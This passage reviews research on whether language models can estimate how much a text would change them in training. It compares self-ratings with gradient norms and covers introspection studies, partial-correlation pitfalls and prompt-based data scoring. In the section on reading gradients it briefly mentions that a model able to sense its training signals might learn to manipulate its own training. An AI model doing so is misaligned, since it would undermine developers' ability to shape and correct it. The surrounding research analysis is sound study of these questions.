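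von Oswald and colleagues also trained a single attention layer on a large number of random problems of this kind. It ended up matching one step of gradient descent almost perfectly, so ordinary training can find this solution. But their layer leaves out the softmax, a step in normal attention that makes the weights positive and makes them add up to 1. The task is linear regression with a squared-error loss, and each token contains an input together with its output, whereas text has no such pairs. The researchers did find evidence that transformers can learn to build the pairs in their early layers. They still expected their result to explain only a limited part of in-context learning.

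The biggest limitation for self-ratings is that the transformer computes the gradient with respect to w, a parameter of the tiny model, rather than its own parameters. Even a chat model that worked exactly this way would compute a different gradient from the one the experimenter measures.

Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, dropped the restrictions on attention and related the prompt to the transformer's own parameters. An ordinary layer with a table of parameters, W, follows each attention layer. Suppose W is just the number 2, and attention gives it an input of 3 without the example and 4 with it. The example then raises the layer's output from 6 to 8. Removing the example and raising W to 8/3 would also produce 8. In general, the smallest change to W that replaces the example is

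ΔW = (Wδ) aᵀ / ‖a‖²

where a is the attention output without the example and δ is the difference the example makes. Reading a text therefore has the same effect on the output as some change to the parameters.

However, Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes this change. They also acknowledge that any series of parameter changes can be written as steps of gradient descent, so writing the changes this way proves little. Their experiment with a transformer trained on linear regression is better evidence, because the implied changes pointed in much the same direction as the gradients from real fine-tuning on the same examples. But the formula gives a different ΔW for each token the model processes next, so there is no single update whose size the model could report. In a single-layer model, the researchers could approximate the many changes with one fixed change. *Equivalence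 of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks* (Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues, 2025) extends the mathematics to the design of Google's Gemma models, where the changes also have to be recalculated for each token.

The evidence from models trained on ordinary text is weaker. *In-context Learning and Gradient Descent Revisited* (Deutch, Magar and colleagues, 2023) compared how the attention outputs of a language model with 1.3 billion parameters changed when it read some examples and when it was fine-tuned on them. The average cosine similarity between the two changes over five tasks was only about 0.09, the same as for a model with random parameters, which cannot learn from a prompt. On another measure, based on how strongly attention weights each token, the trained model scored 0.22 and the random model 0.15.

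They also identified a reason to expect a mismatch, which they call *layer causality*. What happens in a layer when a model reads an example depends only on the layers below it, whereas the change to that layer when the model trains on the example also depends on the layers above, through the backward pass. The researchers designed a version of gradient descent that gives each layer its own prediction error and no signal from the layers above. It resembled in-context learning more closely, raising the first measure from 0.10 to 0.17 over six tasks. If reading is like any kind of training, it is probably a kind that lacks the signals from higher layers that a model would need to know its full gradient.

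Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that the theory relies on models trained specifically for regression, and on parameters unlike those of real models. In the construction by von Oswald and colleagues, more than 99.99 per cent of the entries in two of the parameter tables would have to be zero at the size of LLaMA-7B, and LLaMA's tables are far less sparse. Another difference is that a gradient step on a batch of examples gives the same result whatever their order, but rearranging the examples in a language model's prompt can change its answers a lot.

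Shen and colleagues then compared LLaMA-7B's predictions with up to eight examples in the prompt to its predictions after fine-tuning on those examples. The ten most probable tokens under the two methods overlapped less than those under two orderings of the same prompt. These results count against the very broad claim that the equivalence holds for any language model and any task, though the researchers accept that a narrower version might still hold. In most of their tests, putting the examples in the prompt also helped more than training on them. A model that judged a text by how much it helps in the prompt could therefore overestimate what it would learn from a few training steps.

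Chlon and Huang (2026), in *When Thoughts Become Memory*, treat the prompt and the parameters as two memories and measure how much each improves predictions on new questions. Which memory is more useful depends on the data. In a test on air pressure around wing shapes, a network trained on 128 designs outperformed, in every run, a different model that was given the designs as context. With 32 designs, the model given them as context did better in two runs out of three. They also show that context with no information about a question can still improve the answer, for instance by making the expected format clear. A text's usefulness in a prompt is therefore an unreliable guide to how much the model would learn from it in training.

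### Four routes to an accurate rating

A model doesn't need its gradient to give an accurate self-rating. It could sense its own surprise, simulate how its answers would change after learning, judge the text from general knowledge, or repeat what its training data says about language models. These routes lead to different ratings for the recipe, the news item and the random string:

| Route | Familiar recipe | News item | Random string | Same text, different model |
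|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sensing surprise | Low | Moderate, with a peak at the mayor's name | Highest | Changes with each model's surprisal |
| Simulating later answers | Low | High | Low, unless the questions are about the string | Changes with what each model already knows |
| General knowledge | Low | High | Usually low | Much the same for any capable model |
| Repeating descriptions | Low, or a stock answer | High if it postdates the stated end of training | Low, or a stock answer | Changes with the description, not the parameters |

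*Sensing surprise* would use the comparison between prediction and correct token described above. The ratings should match gradient norm fairly well, including for the random string, but they would be a poor measure of what helps the model on other texts. The model would also have to combine the surprise from every token into one number and express it in its answer, and the theory doesn't guarantee that a model learns to do this.

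To *simulate later answers*, a model would think of questions that the text bears on and estimate how its answers would change. For the news item, it might consider who runs the town and conclude that it would not have known before. This estimates something closer to influence on other inputs than to gradient norm. But the item is already in the prompt, so the model has to estimate what it would have said without it. The simulation also works only if having a text in the prompt changes answers in roughly the same way as training on it. Jiao, Gao and colleagues (2024) state this as a hypothesis in *On the Feasibility of In-Context Probing for Data Attribution* and find that it fails when the text and the questions involve different kinds of task.

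*General knowledge* requires no information about the particular model. It gives a clear answer for the recipe and the news item, but the random string could get a high or a low rating, because a model that knows how gradients work might reason that noise produces a large gradient. Ratings based on general knowledge could be quite accurate, especially if Hu and colleagues are right to suspect that a token's importance depends mostly on the text. They should fail when a text's appearance is misleading. For example, a serial number looks random, but the model may predict it almost perfectly if it appeared thousands of times in the training data.

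*Repeating descriptions* means relying on statements about language models from the training data, such as "I don't learn from our conversations" or the date when the model's training data ends. The first statement is usually true, but it can't help rank texts because it applies equally to all of them. The date can help in rating news. An experimenter could detect this route by telling the model that it is a different system with a later cutoff date. If its rating of a news item then falls, the rating depends on the description, because the parameters haven't changed.

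A complementary test changes the parameters and keeps the description the same. The experimenter trains the model on the news item until it predicts the item well, then asks for a rating in a new conversation. The rating should now be lower if the model senses its surprise or simulates answers, and unchanged if it relies on a stock description. The result is harder to predict if the model relies on general knowledge. Once it has learned who the mayor is, it may assume that the fact is well known, so its rating could fall even if it never consults its surprise. A model may also mix these routes, using surprise for one text and a stock phrase for another.

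### A proposal to let a model read a gradient

In all four routes, the model never receives the gradient. Africa's proposal would give it the gradient with respect to the activations at a single layer. This *activation gradient* has one entry per activation, so an experimenter can add it directly to the activations.

The model would first have to learn what such gradients mean, but no dataset of gradients with descriptions exists. Africa proposes creating one. Suppose a model answers "London" where the correct answer is "Paris". The experimenter computes the activation gradient for this correction, adds it to the activations, and checks how the predictions change. If "Paris" becomes more likely and "London" less likely, a stronger model writes a label such as "Geographical correction from UK to France". The experimenter then trains a small add-on network to convert gradients into a form the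 model can use, and asks the model to describe the "pressure" it feels.

A model could cheat by guessing the correction from the prompt. To rule this out, Africa would take the gradient from a mistake about history and insert it while the model reads about biology. The model passes if it ignores the biology and reports pressure to correct a historical date. Africa suggests that a model with this ability could detect malicious training signals before they permanently change it. It might also learn to manipulate its own training, one of the risks that motivate the proposal.

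There is some reason to think the first step could work. When Katz and colleagues computed the gradient for changing a model's completion of "Lionel Messi plays for" to "Paris", they could translate parts of it into tokens, including "team". In *Steering Awareness*, Rivera and Africa (2025) trained models to name concepts that an experimenter had added to their activations. But the models recognized only additions that pointed in roughly the same directions as those in training, so reading gradients would probably require separate training. Misleading text in the prompt also reduced one model's accuracy to 70 per cent, and the history-and-biology test should expose this kind of error.

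Even a success would leave much of the original question open. The experimenter computes the gradient and inserts it, so the model would be interpreting a signal from outside. It might not even need to interpret the gradient, since the insertion makes "Paris" more probable and the model could describe that shift instead. The labels also describe only what the correction is about, while a self-rating is meant to estimate its size.

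The activation gradient is also an imperfect proxy for the effect of training. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026), which uses activation gradients to study fine-tuning, points out that training changes the parameters and affects activations only through them. The parameter update combines the losses from many token positions. So a model could describe its activation gradient perfectly and still be wrong about how a training step would change the model.

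## What a correlation between ratings and gradients would show

Suppose an experimenter collects a model's self-ratings for 400 texts, computes the gradient norm of each text, and finds a correlation of 0.50 between the two. This is good evidence that the ratings are at least roughly *accurate*. It isn't yet evidence of privileged access, because another model might have given the same ratings. It also doesn't show *causal grounding*, meaning that the ratings depend on the internal quantity they describe and would change if it did.

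Each of these claims requires more evidence than the one before. The experimenter can check accuracy with just the ratings and the gradients. Testing for privileged access also requires ratings from an outside observer. Testing for causal grounding requires changing something inside the model and checking whether the ratings change too.

A model's rating can be accurate, and better than an observer's, without being grounded. For example, the serial number appeared so often in a model's training data that its gradient is small, so a rating of 2 out of 10 is accurate. An observer model that sees only random-looking digits might rate it 9. The difference suggests that the first model has information the observer lacks, but that information may be only a memorized statement that it knows this number. If so, its rating would stay at 2 even if further training made it forget the digits.

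### Subtracting what an observer knows

Suppose the observer model rates the same 400 texts for how much they would teach the first model. Its ratings have a correlation of 0.60 with the first model's gradient norms, and 0.80 with the first model's self-ratings. The observer is therefore better than the model at rating the model's own gradients. The self-ratings could still contain some information that the observer lacks. A *partial correlation* measures this, by removing from two quantities whatever a third can predict about them:

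r = (r_sg − r_so · r_og) / √((1 − r_so²)(1 − r_og²))

The self-ratings are s, the gradient norm is g and the observer's ratings are o. The numerator is 0.50 − 0.80 × 0.60 = 0.02 and the denominator is √(0.36 × 0.64) = 0.48, so the partial correlation is about 0.04. With 400 texts, chance often produces a value of 0.05, so there is almost no sign that the self-ratings contain information about gradient norm that the observer's ratings lack.

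If the two sets of ratings had a correlation of 0.40 instead of 0.80, the partial correlation would be very different, at 0.35, even though the self-ratings would be no more accurate.

The model may have used its internal state even if the partial correlation is near zero. Two models trained on similar data will assign low probability to many of the same texts. If each model rated texts by how badly it predicted them, their ratings would match, and the first model's ratings would seem to add nothing to the observer's. To detect privileged access, the experimenter needs texts that one model predicts well and the other predicts badly.

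Ratings can be useful without privileged access. A developer who wants to remove familiar recipes from a fine-tuning dataset needs a good ranking, whether it comes from self-knowledge or general knowledge. In this example, the developer should ask the observer, whose ratings are more accurate.

Psychologists have made the same comparison in people, using judgments of learning. *Making judgments of learning (JOLs) for oneself versus others* (Wei, Soderstrom and Meade, 2025) reviews an experiment in which learners predicted their own recall and two other groups predicted it for them. The listeners heard the learners' answers during each test, while the observers heard only noise. In the first round, the three groups were about equally accurate. In later rounds, the learners did better than the observers, but the listeners did as well as the learners. Information about past performance helped,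 and an outsider could use it too. An observer model should therefore be given some of the first model's gradient norms on other texts. Otherwise, the first model might predict better only because the observer had too little information about it.

### Noise in the observer's ratings

The calculation above assumes that the observer's ratings perfectly measure what general knowledge can predict. In practice the ratings are noisy, which can make a model appear to have privileged access when it has none.

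Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, illustrate the problem with simulated data on ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. Both rise on hot days, and their correlation is 0.49. Controlling for the recorded temperature reduces it to −0.02. Controlling instead for people's ratings of how hot it felt leaves a partial correlation of 0.33, because the ratings capture temperature only roughly. A spurious partial correlation appeared in 92 per cent of 10,000 simulations. Collecting more data makes the error more likely, because the leftover correlation is easier to detect in a larger sample.

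*Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* gives a formula for the size of the leftover. It depends on the *reliability* of the control, which is the share of its variation that reflects the quantity of interest and not noise. Suppose general knowledge fully explains the match between self-ratings and gradient norm. A perfect measure of general knowledge would have a correlation of 0.80 with the self-ratings and 0.60 with gradient norm, so these two have a correlation of 0.48 with each other. With a reliability of ρ, the partial correlation is

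(0.48 − ρ × 0.48) / √((1 − 0.64ρ)(1 − 0.36ρ))

With a perfect control, the reliability ρ is 1 and the partial correlation is 0, as it should be. At a reliability of 0.4, which Westfall and Yarkoni consider typical of a single question in psychology, the partial correlation is 0.36. If the experimenter averages six such ratings with independent noise, the reliability rises to 0.8 and the partial correlation falls to 0.16. In a sample of 400 texts, even 0.16 would look like clear evidence of privileged access. The experimenter therefore has to estimate the reliability by repeating the observer's ratings, and use a statistical model that accounts for it.

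### Competing definitions of introspection

Researchers often describe accurate self-reports as introspection, but they disagree about whether the word requires privileged access, causal grounding or both.

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) say that a model introspects on a fact about itself if it reports the fact correctly and a stronger model with the same training data does not. They fine-tuned models to predict their own behaviour. A typical question gave the start of a sentence and asked what the second character of the model's completion would be. The model had to answer immediately, without writing the completion first. The researchers then fine-tuned a second model on the same facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompt.

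Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behaviour correctly 48.5 per cent of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behaviour correctly 31.8 per cent of the time. GPT-4o scored 49.4 per cent on itself, and Llama scored 36.6 per cent on GPT-4o. Each model predicted itself better than the other model did, so the advantage can't come from one model being more capable. More training examples didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy on Llama levelled off at about 35 per cent.

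Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Where its behaviour changed, its self-predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4 per cent of the time and the old behaviour 21.7 per cent.

Developers have since replaced these models, but the design is still a good way to test for privileged access. The advantage was narrow. GPT-4o was slightly better than Llama at predicting whether Llama would change its answer after a user asked "Are you sure?" Models also failed to predict features of long responses, such as the main character's name in a story they would write. Binder and colleagues suggest that the models succeeded through *self-simulation*, working out the answer internally and then reading off its second character. That would explain the failures on long responses, which don't fit into a single forward pass. It also limits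 what the result implies for self-ratings, because a model can simulate its own answer in a forward pass, but an ordinary forward pass doesn't compute a gradient.

Comșa and Shanahan call a self-report introspective, even without privileged access, if it is accurate and a causal process links it to the internal state it describes. Their example is *temperature*, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses among probable tokens. Gemini can't access this setting directly, but it can reread its own text and infer a low temperature from predictable prose. Comșa and Shanahan count this as a minimal case of introspection because the temperature affected the text, which in turn affected the report. A report can therefore be causally grounded without privileged access, since anyone else could read the same text.

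Song, Lederman and colleagues (2025), in *Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, object that this definition is too loose. Suppose an experimenter takes a sleeping person's temperature and shows them the thermometer when they wake up. The person can correctly report a fever, but we wouldn't call that introspection. Song and colleagues also found that models' reports of their sampling temperature weren't robust. GPT and Gemini models nearly always reported a high temperature when asked for a "crazy" sentence and a low one when asked for a factual sentence, whatever the real setting. They were no better at judging their own temperature than at judging that of other models.

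Song and colleagues propose that introspection has to be more reliable than any method an outsider could use with the same compute or less. An engineer with access to a model's probabilities can calculate a text's surprisal in one forward pass, which takes no more compute than having the model read and rate the text. A self-rating that only reflected surprisal would therefore fail this standard, even if no other language model could match the rating's reliability.

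The looser definition is defensible. Comșa and Shanahan note that, on some philosophical accounts, people discern their own mental states much as they discern other people's. If so, requiring privileged access might exclude much of human introspection. The psychological evidence partly supports them, since Wei and colleagues conclude that people mostly use cues to infer what they will remember. But some of those cues, such as how easily a word came to mind, are normally available only to the learner. A model's surprise could be a similar cue, so a rating could involve both inference and privileged access.

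### Why accuracy and access may not be enough

Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that introspection requires both privileged access and *second-order computation*, in which the model represents something about its own processing. Suppose a model has an internal feature that rises with surprise and directly makes the answer "9" more probable. Its ratings could be accurate, go beyond what an observer knows, and depend on its surprise. Singh and colleagues still wouldn't call this introspection without evidence that the feature represents surprise *as a fact about the model*. A model that classifies film reviews as positive or negative also relies on its activations, but nobody thinks it is introspecting about them.

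This extra condition matters little to someone who only wants to know whether self-ratings can estimate gradients. The paper's experiments on privileged access matter more. In earlier work by other researchers, language models learned from examples to predict labels calculated from their own activations. Singh and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the same labels, using only the numbers that represent the input words before the language model's first layer. Their classifier did at least as well as the language models. When Singh and colleagues broke the link between the labels and the texts' meaning, the language models' accuracy fell almost to the level of always choosing the more common label.

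They found the same in a task about conflicting beliefs, where a prompt might claim that the capital of France is Rome. The language models had to predict which of three groups their internal response fell into, and were right 42 to 54 per cent of the time. A classifier that saw only two names, such as "Paris" and "Rome", was right 48 to 57 per cent of the time.

Gradient norm is also calculated from a model's internals, and a classifier might predict it from the words of a text alone. A test of self-ratings therefore needs such a classifier as a control, as well as an observer model.

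Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026), in *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, reserve the word "introspection" for reports that are both accurate and causally grounded, and look for that grounding inside the model. They trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model to make choices for 100 fictional characters with different preferences. For example, one character might care a great deal about a washing machine's noise and very little about its price. The model learned from the characters' choices without seeing the numbers that defined their preferences. In separate conversations, the researchers asked it how much weight it gave each attribute.

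Early in training, the model's choices already correlated at 0.82 with the intended preferences, but its reports correlated at only 0.25 with the preferences its choices revealed. Later, these correlations rose to 0.92 and 0.83, although nobody had trained the model to report its preferences. Good performance on a task can thus come well before accurate self-reports about it.

Atkinson and colleagues then trained pairs of small add-ons for new characters, one on the early version of the model and one on the late version. They estimated how much each part of an add-on contributed to the choices and to the reports. The two sets of contributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.34 in the models that reported accurately and 0.08 in the others, which suggests that accurate reports drew on some of the same parameters as the choices. But the similarities in the two groups overlapped, so the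 method can't reliably classify a single model. An accurate model with a low similarity might be a "correct confabulator", the researchers' term for a model whose reports are right but come from a mechanism unrelated to its choices.

A self-rating can't be grounded in gradient norm itself, because the norm can change while the model's output stays the same. Suppose a tiny model's output is a × b × x, where a and b are parameters and the input x is 1. The output is the same whether a and b are both 1 or are 2 and 0.5. If the error at the output is 1, the gradient is (1, 1) in the first case and (0.5, 2) in the second, so the norm rises from 1.41 to 2.06. An experimenter can do the same to a transformer by doubling the table of parameters that produces the values in an attention layer and halving the table that follows it. This changes the gradient norm but nothing the model writes, including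 its self-rating. At best, a rating could be grounded in something that helps determine the gradient, such as surprisal.

### Evidence for privileged access without fine-tuning

Binder and colleagues had to fine-tune their models before any advantage appeared. *Me, Myself, and π* (Naphade, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) reports an advantage without such training. Its benchmark, Introspect-Bench, has four tasks. A model predicts a particular word in its next response, predicts what it will decide about an ethical dilemma after reasoning, identifies which of five similar questions led to one of its answers, and guesses a secret word from clues it wrote. On average, models did better on questions about themselves than other models did on the same questions (p = 0.021).

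This challenges the view that privileged access appears only after special training. But the comparison is weaker than the one in *Looking Inward*, because the outside models had no training on the behaviour they were predicting. The paper also compares each model with an average over other models, so a single well-informed outside model might still have matched it.

When Naphade and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 to predict its eventual decision about a dilemma without reasoning first, its prediction was closer to that decision than its immediate answer was. They interpret this as evidence that the model has access to its long-term behaviour. But in a similar test on a Qwen model, they found that asking for a prediction made the model spread its attention more widely over the dilemma, which they suggest leads to a more careful analysis. GPT-5.2 might therefore have predicted its decision better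 because it analysed the dilemma more carefully, without knowing anything special about itself.

Introspect-Bench is also about behaviour. The paper distinguishes *policy introspection*, which concerns what a model will write, from *mechanistic introspection*, which concerns its parameters and internal activity. Rating gradient norms falls under mechanistic introspection, which Naphade and colleagues describe as very limited even in large models. They leave testing it to future work. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), an overview of the field, calls the evidence for privileged access mixed. That seems fair for behaviour, but there is still no evidence about gradients.

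### A test that could separate the claims

A good test could start with two models of similar ability, A and B, and several hundred texts of equal length. Each model would rate how important every text is for its own learning and for the other model's. The texts should include some that only A has trained on and some that only B has. If A rates a serial number as 2 and B rates it as 9, and each rating matches that model's gradients, the serial number's appearance can't explain both ratings.

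The texts should also include groups that share a topic and have nearly the same surprisal for the model that rates them. Gradient norms will still differ within each group, since surprisal doesn't fully determine them. If self-ratings predict gradient norm only when surprisal varies, the model may have access only to its surprisal. If self-ratings also predict gradient norm within these groups, and observers' ratings don't, the model has access to something else that affects the gradient.

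The experimenter would compare the model's rating of each text with the text's gradient norm, the change in loss after one training step, the text's influence on answers to questions about it, and what copies of the model retain after training on it.

A model may take "How important is this text for your learning?" to be about usefulness, so the experimenter should also ask how much one training step on the text would change its parameters, and how well it would remember the text afterwards. Each question needs several wordings and repetitions. It also helps to record the probability of every possible rating, not just the rating the model gives. In *Open-Weight Masked Introspection*, one Qwen model always gave the same yes-or-no answer about whether someone had altered its computation, but its confidence in that answer was informative. Similarly, a model that always answers "7" could still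 give "8" a higher probability for some texts than for others.

These comparisons test accuracy and privileged access. To test causal grounding, the experimenter would train a copy of the model on some of the texts, as described earlier, and then ask it for new ratings. They would also train a control copy on unrelated texts for the same number of steps, in case extra training on any text shifts the ratings.

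Even if the ratings fell only for the texts in the training, they might not be caused by the internal state they are supposed to report. *Tests of LLM introspection need to rule out causal bypassing* (Morris and Plunkett, 2025) uses the term *causal bypassing* for cases where an intervention changes both an internal state and the report about it, without the state causing the report. For example, after training on the news item, the model may give it a low rating only because it now assumes that the mayor is well known.

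Experimenters could reduce this problem by using meaningless strings, which contain no facts that could make them seem well known. They could also train another copy of the model on *statements about* a string, such as "String K was in your training data many times", without ever showing it the string. This changes the copy's description of itself but shouldn't change its surprise at the string. If training on the statements and training on the string both lower the rating, the model may be relying on a stored description. If only training on the string lowers it, causal grounding is more plausible but not certain, because that training might separately teach the model to treat the string as familiar.

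| Result | Most likely meaning |
|---|---|
| Self-ratings match none of the measures | The ratings aren't accurate, or the model understood the question differently |
| Self-ratings match, but observers or a text classifier do as well | The ratings are accurate but show no privileged access |
| Self-ratings do better than observers, but only when surprisal varies | The model has privileged access to its surprise |
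| Self-ratings do better than observers even at equal surprisal | The model has access to something else that affects the gradient |
| Ratings fall after training on a string, but not after training on statements about it | The ratings probably depend on the model's own response to the string |
| Ratings fall equally after both kinds of training | The model may be repeating what it has learned about itself |

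### Reports about motives and feelings

Passing every part of this test wouldn't justify trusting a model's answers to other questions about itself, such as why it refused a request or whether it is content. There is no reason to assume that a model that can report one internal state accurately can report all of them.

*Skepticism about Introspection in LLMs* argues that a model could need a separate mechanism to report each kind of internal state. Suppose developers occasionally copied a model's activations from one position in a text to the next, and trained the model to count the copies. The model would probably become good at this, but we would have no reason to expect it to report anything else about itself well. The evidence so far fits this view. Binder and colleagues found that training models to predict their own behaviour did not consistently improve their results on most other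 tests of self-knowledge. On Introspect-Bench, Llama 3.3 70B scored best at predicting its own words and decisions, but well below Grok 4.1 Fast at identifying which question had led to an answer.

Even when part of a model's reply is accurate, the rest may not be. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (Lindsey, 2026) describes a Claude model that noticed a concept the experimenter had injected, connected it with shouting, and called it "overly intense". Lindsey could verify that a concept had been injected and which one it was, but the description of its intensity may have been an embellishment.

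Developers may train a model directly on how to talk about its feelings, which makes Claude Mythos 5.1's answers about its own welfare hard to interpret. They have little reason to train a model on how to rate its gradients. A model could therefore be honest and accurate about how much it would learn from a recipe, and still answer as it was trained to when someone asks how it feels.

Experimenters can create some cases where they know a model's motives, as Atkinson and colleagues did by training preferences into a model, but nobody knows how to create such cases for feelings.

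## Prompt-based scores compared with gradient-based ones

Nobody seems to have compared a model's ratings of texts with that model's own parameter gradients, but researchers have compared gradients with two prompt-based measures that take less compute. One is the change in a model's answers when a training example comes before the question. The other is the score a model gives to another model's training data.

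### Training examples in the prompt

Jiao and colleagues scored training examples in three ways, using a set of test questions with known answers. The *in-context score* puts the example in the prompt before each question and counts how often the correct answer becomes more probable:

C(x) = (1/M) Σ 1[ p(aⱼ | x, qⱼ) > p(aⱼ | qⱼ) ]

Here x is the example, qⱼ and aⱼ are a question and its answer, and M is the number of questions. The bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. An example that makes the correct answer more probable for 80 of 100 questions scores 0.8. The size of each improvement doesn't matter, so a rise from 2 to 3 per cent counts as much as a rise from 2 to 60 per cent.

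The *one-step score* is the same count, made after training. The researchers take one training step on the example, leave it out of the prompt, and count the answers that have become more probable. The remaining score is the dot product of the example's gradient and the test questions' gradients.

The dot product approximates the effect of a small training step, so these two scores should rank examples similarly. The in-context score should agree with them only if reading an example works much like training on it. Agreement would be useful because scoring the whole Alpaca dataset took 10 hours of GPU time with prompts and 90 with gradients.

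The test questions were 100 instructions from Alpaca, a dataset of 52,000 instructions with responses. The training examples came from Alpaca, about 9,000 short factual questions, roughly 8,000 questions about a supplied passage, and 25,000 stretches of raw text. Each cell below gives two rank correlations, the first for Pythia-1b and the second for Llama-3.2-3B.

| Training examples | In-context score and dot product | In-context and one-step scores | One-step score and dot product |
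|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca instructions | 0.73, 0.54 | 0.61, 0.36 | 0.78, 0.57 |
| Factual questions | 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.13 | 0.78, 0.87 |
| Questions about a passage | 0.21, 0.13 | 0.17, 0.26 | 0.86, 0.88 |
| Raw text | 0.07, 0.12 | 0.03, 0.05 | 0.65, 0.63 |

The last column is high for every kind of data, so the dot product is a reasonable estimate of what a training step does. The in-context score agrees with the other two only when the training examples and the test questions both come from Alpaca. In the other cases, the disagreement therefore comes from a difference between the effects of prompting and training.

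Even in the Alpaca row, the theory doesn't fully explain the numbers. If the in-context score matched the dot product only because both reflect the one-step score, their correlation for Pythia should be about 0.61 × 0.78, or 0.48, but it is 0.73. The one-step score may be noisy, since it counts very small changes in probability. Alternatively, some property of the examples, such as a long and typical response, may raise both the in-context score and the dot product.

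Similar subject matter improved the agreement between the in-context score and the dot product only when the task was also the same. Within Alpaca, agreement fell as the training and test examples became less similar in meaning. But when the training examples were passages or raw text, choosing ones closer in meaning to the test instructions didn't improve agreement.

A news item about Ilse Brandt is raw text, so the bottom row is the most relevant to it. A model that estimated its own learning by simulating how the item changes its answers could be badly wrong about what training would do. The evidence doesn't test this case directly, though, because the test instructions were unrelated to the raw text. The correlation might be higher for questions about the text itself, such as who runs the town.

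### Do the two scores choose equally good data?

Jiao and colleagues also fine-tuned Pythia-1b on 700 examples at a time, drawn from groups with different in-context scores. For comparison, they drew examples from equally large groups with the highest dot products. GPT-4 Turbo then compared each fine-tuned model's responses to 805 instructions with those of the original Pythia.

The model fine-tuned on examples with an in-context score above 0.5 won 62.1 per cent of comparisons, as did the model fine-tuned on the matching group chosen by dot product. With a threshold of 0.8, the win rates were 61.4 per cent for the in-context score and 64.0 per cent for the dot product, and with 0.85 they were 62.3 and 63.0 per cent. With 805 instructions, differences of two or three points could easily be chance, so the two methods seem about equally good at choosing Alpaca data.

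But both scores did much worse with the highest-scoring examples, those above 0.9, where the win rate fell to 51.8 per cent for the in-context score and 56.0 per cent for the dot product. Examples with an in-context score of 0.5 or less gave 56.7 per cent, so the lowest-scoring examples trained a better model than the highest-scoring ones. Perhaps the top examples are too alike to teach much as a group. These results show that two scores can agree with each other and both be poor at identifying the most valuable examples.

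The two methods also agree less on individual questions than the correlations suggest. For an instruction to list the first ten prime numbers, both ranked that same instruction first among the training examples, but their top fives shared no other examples. The in-context score favoured requests for a random password and a random string, while the dot product favoured sorting algorithms.

### The same comparison with linear rules

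Jiao and colleagues controlled task and content separately by using a small transformer trained to work out linear rules from examples. If the rule is "multiply by 3", for instance, the examples 1 → 3 and 2 → 6 share a task but differ in content. The examples 1 → 3 and 1 → −2 have the same input but follow different rules. The experiments used lists of numbers instead of single numbers so that the researchers could adjust how similar two rules or two inputs were.

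The in-context score and the dot product agreed well when the example and the test followed the same rule, unless the inputs were very different. They agreed poorly when the rules differed. This broadly matches the results on text, although here similar inputs could partly make up for different rules.

The agreement also broke down as the number of examples in the prompt rose towards 40. Jiao and colleagues suggest that an example's value may be different in a group than alone. This is a problem for self-ratings too, because developers train on many texts but a model usually rates one at a time.

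### What the in-context score doesn't test

The in-context score comes from the model's probabilities, not from asking the model how important an example is. The experimenter chooses the questions, supplies the correct answers, runs the model with and without the example, and compares the results. The score could therefore be informative even for a model that answered "7" whenever it was asked to rate an example's importance.

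Jiao and colleagues therefore show what information an experimenter can get from a model by prompting it. To include the same information in a self-rating, the model would have to simulate its later answers without this help, and mostly without knowing the correct ones. The experiments don't show whether any model can do this.

### Asking one model to rate data for another

Developers prompt models to rate training data. *A Survey of LLM × DATA* (2025) treats these ratings and influence estimates as separate families of methods, which may be partly why few researchers have compared the two.

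*How to Train Data-Efficient LLMs* (Sachdeva, Coleman and colleagues, 2024) introduces Ask-LLM, a method whose prompt is close in wording to a request for a self-rating. A model is given a paragraph and asked whether it would be informative for pre-training a large language model. According to the prompt, an informative text should be well formatted, contain usable knowledge and have no harmful content. The score is the probability the model assigns to "yes".

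The raters were Flan-T5 models, which had already been trained to follow instructions. Sachdeva and colleagues used the raters' scores to choose data for new T5 models trained from scratch. The rater was therefore never the model being trained, and the question in its prompt was about language models in general.

A T5 model with 800 million parameters, trained on the best-rated fifth of the data, closed 33 per cent of the performance gap between the same model trained on all the data and the next larger size. Training on a random fifth widened the gap slightly, and training on the texts with the lowest surprisal widened it much more. Even selecting data with a rater of only 60 million parameters worked better than selecting by surprisal, which suggests that useful ratings don't require much knowledge of the model that will learn from the text.

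The ratings had no rank correlation with surprisal as measured by ordinary T5 models. Since gradient norm tends to rise with surprisal, the ratings probably wouldn't have correlated with gradient norm either. The raters may still have been sensitive to surprisal. A sensible rater would give low ratings both to a page that repeats one phrase, which has very low surprisal, and to a string of random characters, which has very high surprisal. If the ratings peaked at intermediate surprisal, the rank correlation could be zero even though ratings and surprisal were closely related.

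Wettig, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *QuRating*, asked GPT-3.5 to compare texts in pairs. It judged which text had the better writing style, more facts, more educational value, or a greater need for expertise. The researchers then converted these choices into ratings with the Bradley–Terry model, which assumes that

p(B beats A) = 1 / (1 + e^−(s_B − s_A))

where s_A and s_B are the ratings of the two texts. If B's rating is 1 point higher than A's, for example, B should win 73 per cent of the time.

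GPT-3.5 judged writing style more reliably when it compared two documents than when it scored each one separately. Wettig and colleagues ranked ten documents by style themselves and counted how many of the 45 possible pairs the model put in the same order. It matched their order on roughly 36 pairs when it rated each document from 1 to 10, and on about 40 when it compared documents directly. An experimenter could likewise ask a model which of two texts would change it more, and repeat the question with the texts in the opposite order to cancel any preference for the first or second.

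For the main experiment, Wettig and colleagues trained a smaller model to imitate GPT-3.5's judgments and used it to rate a large collection of texts. They then trained new models with 1.3 billion parameters on different selections of these texts. Choosing texts for educational value improved test performance about as much as training for 50 per cent longer. Models trained on texts chosen for writing style were the best at predicting new text, but the choice did little for other tasks. Models trained on only the top-rated texts did very well on some tasks and poorly on others. As with Jiao and colleagues' highest-scoring examples, a text's value depends on what else is in the training set.

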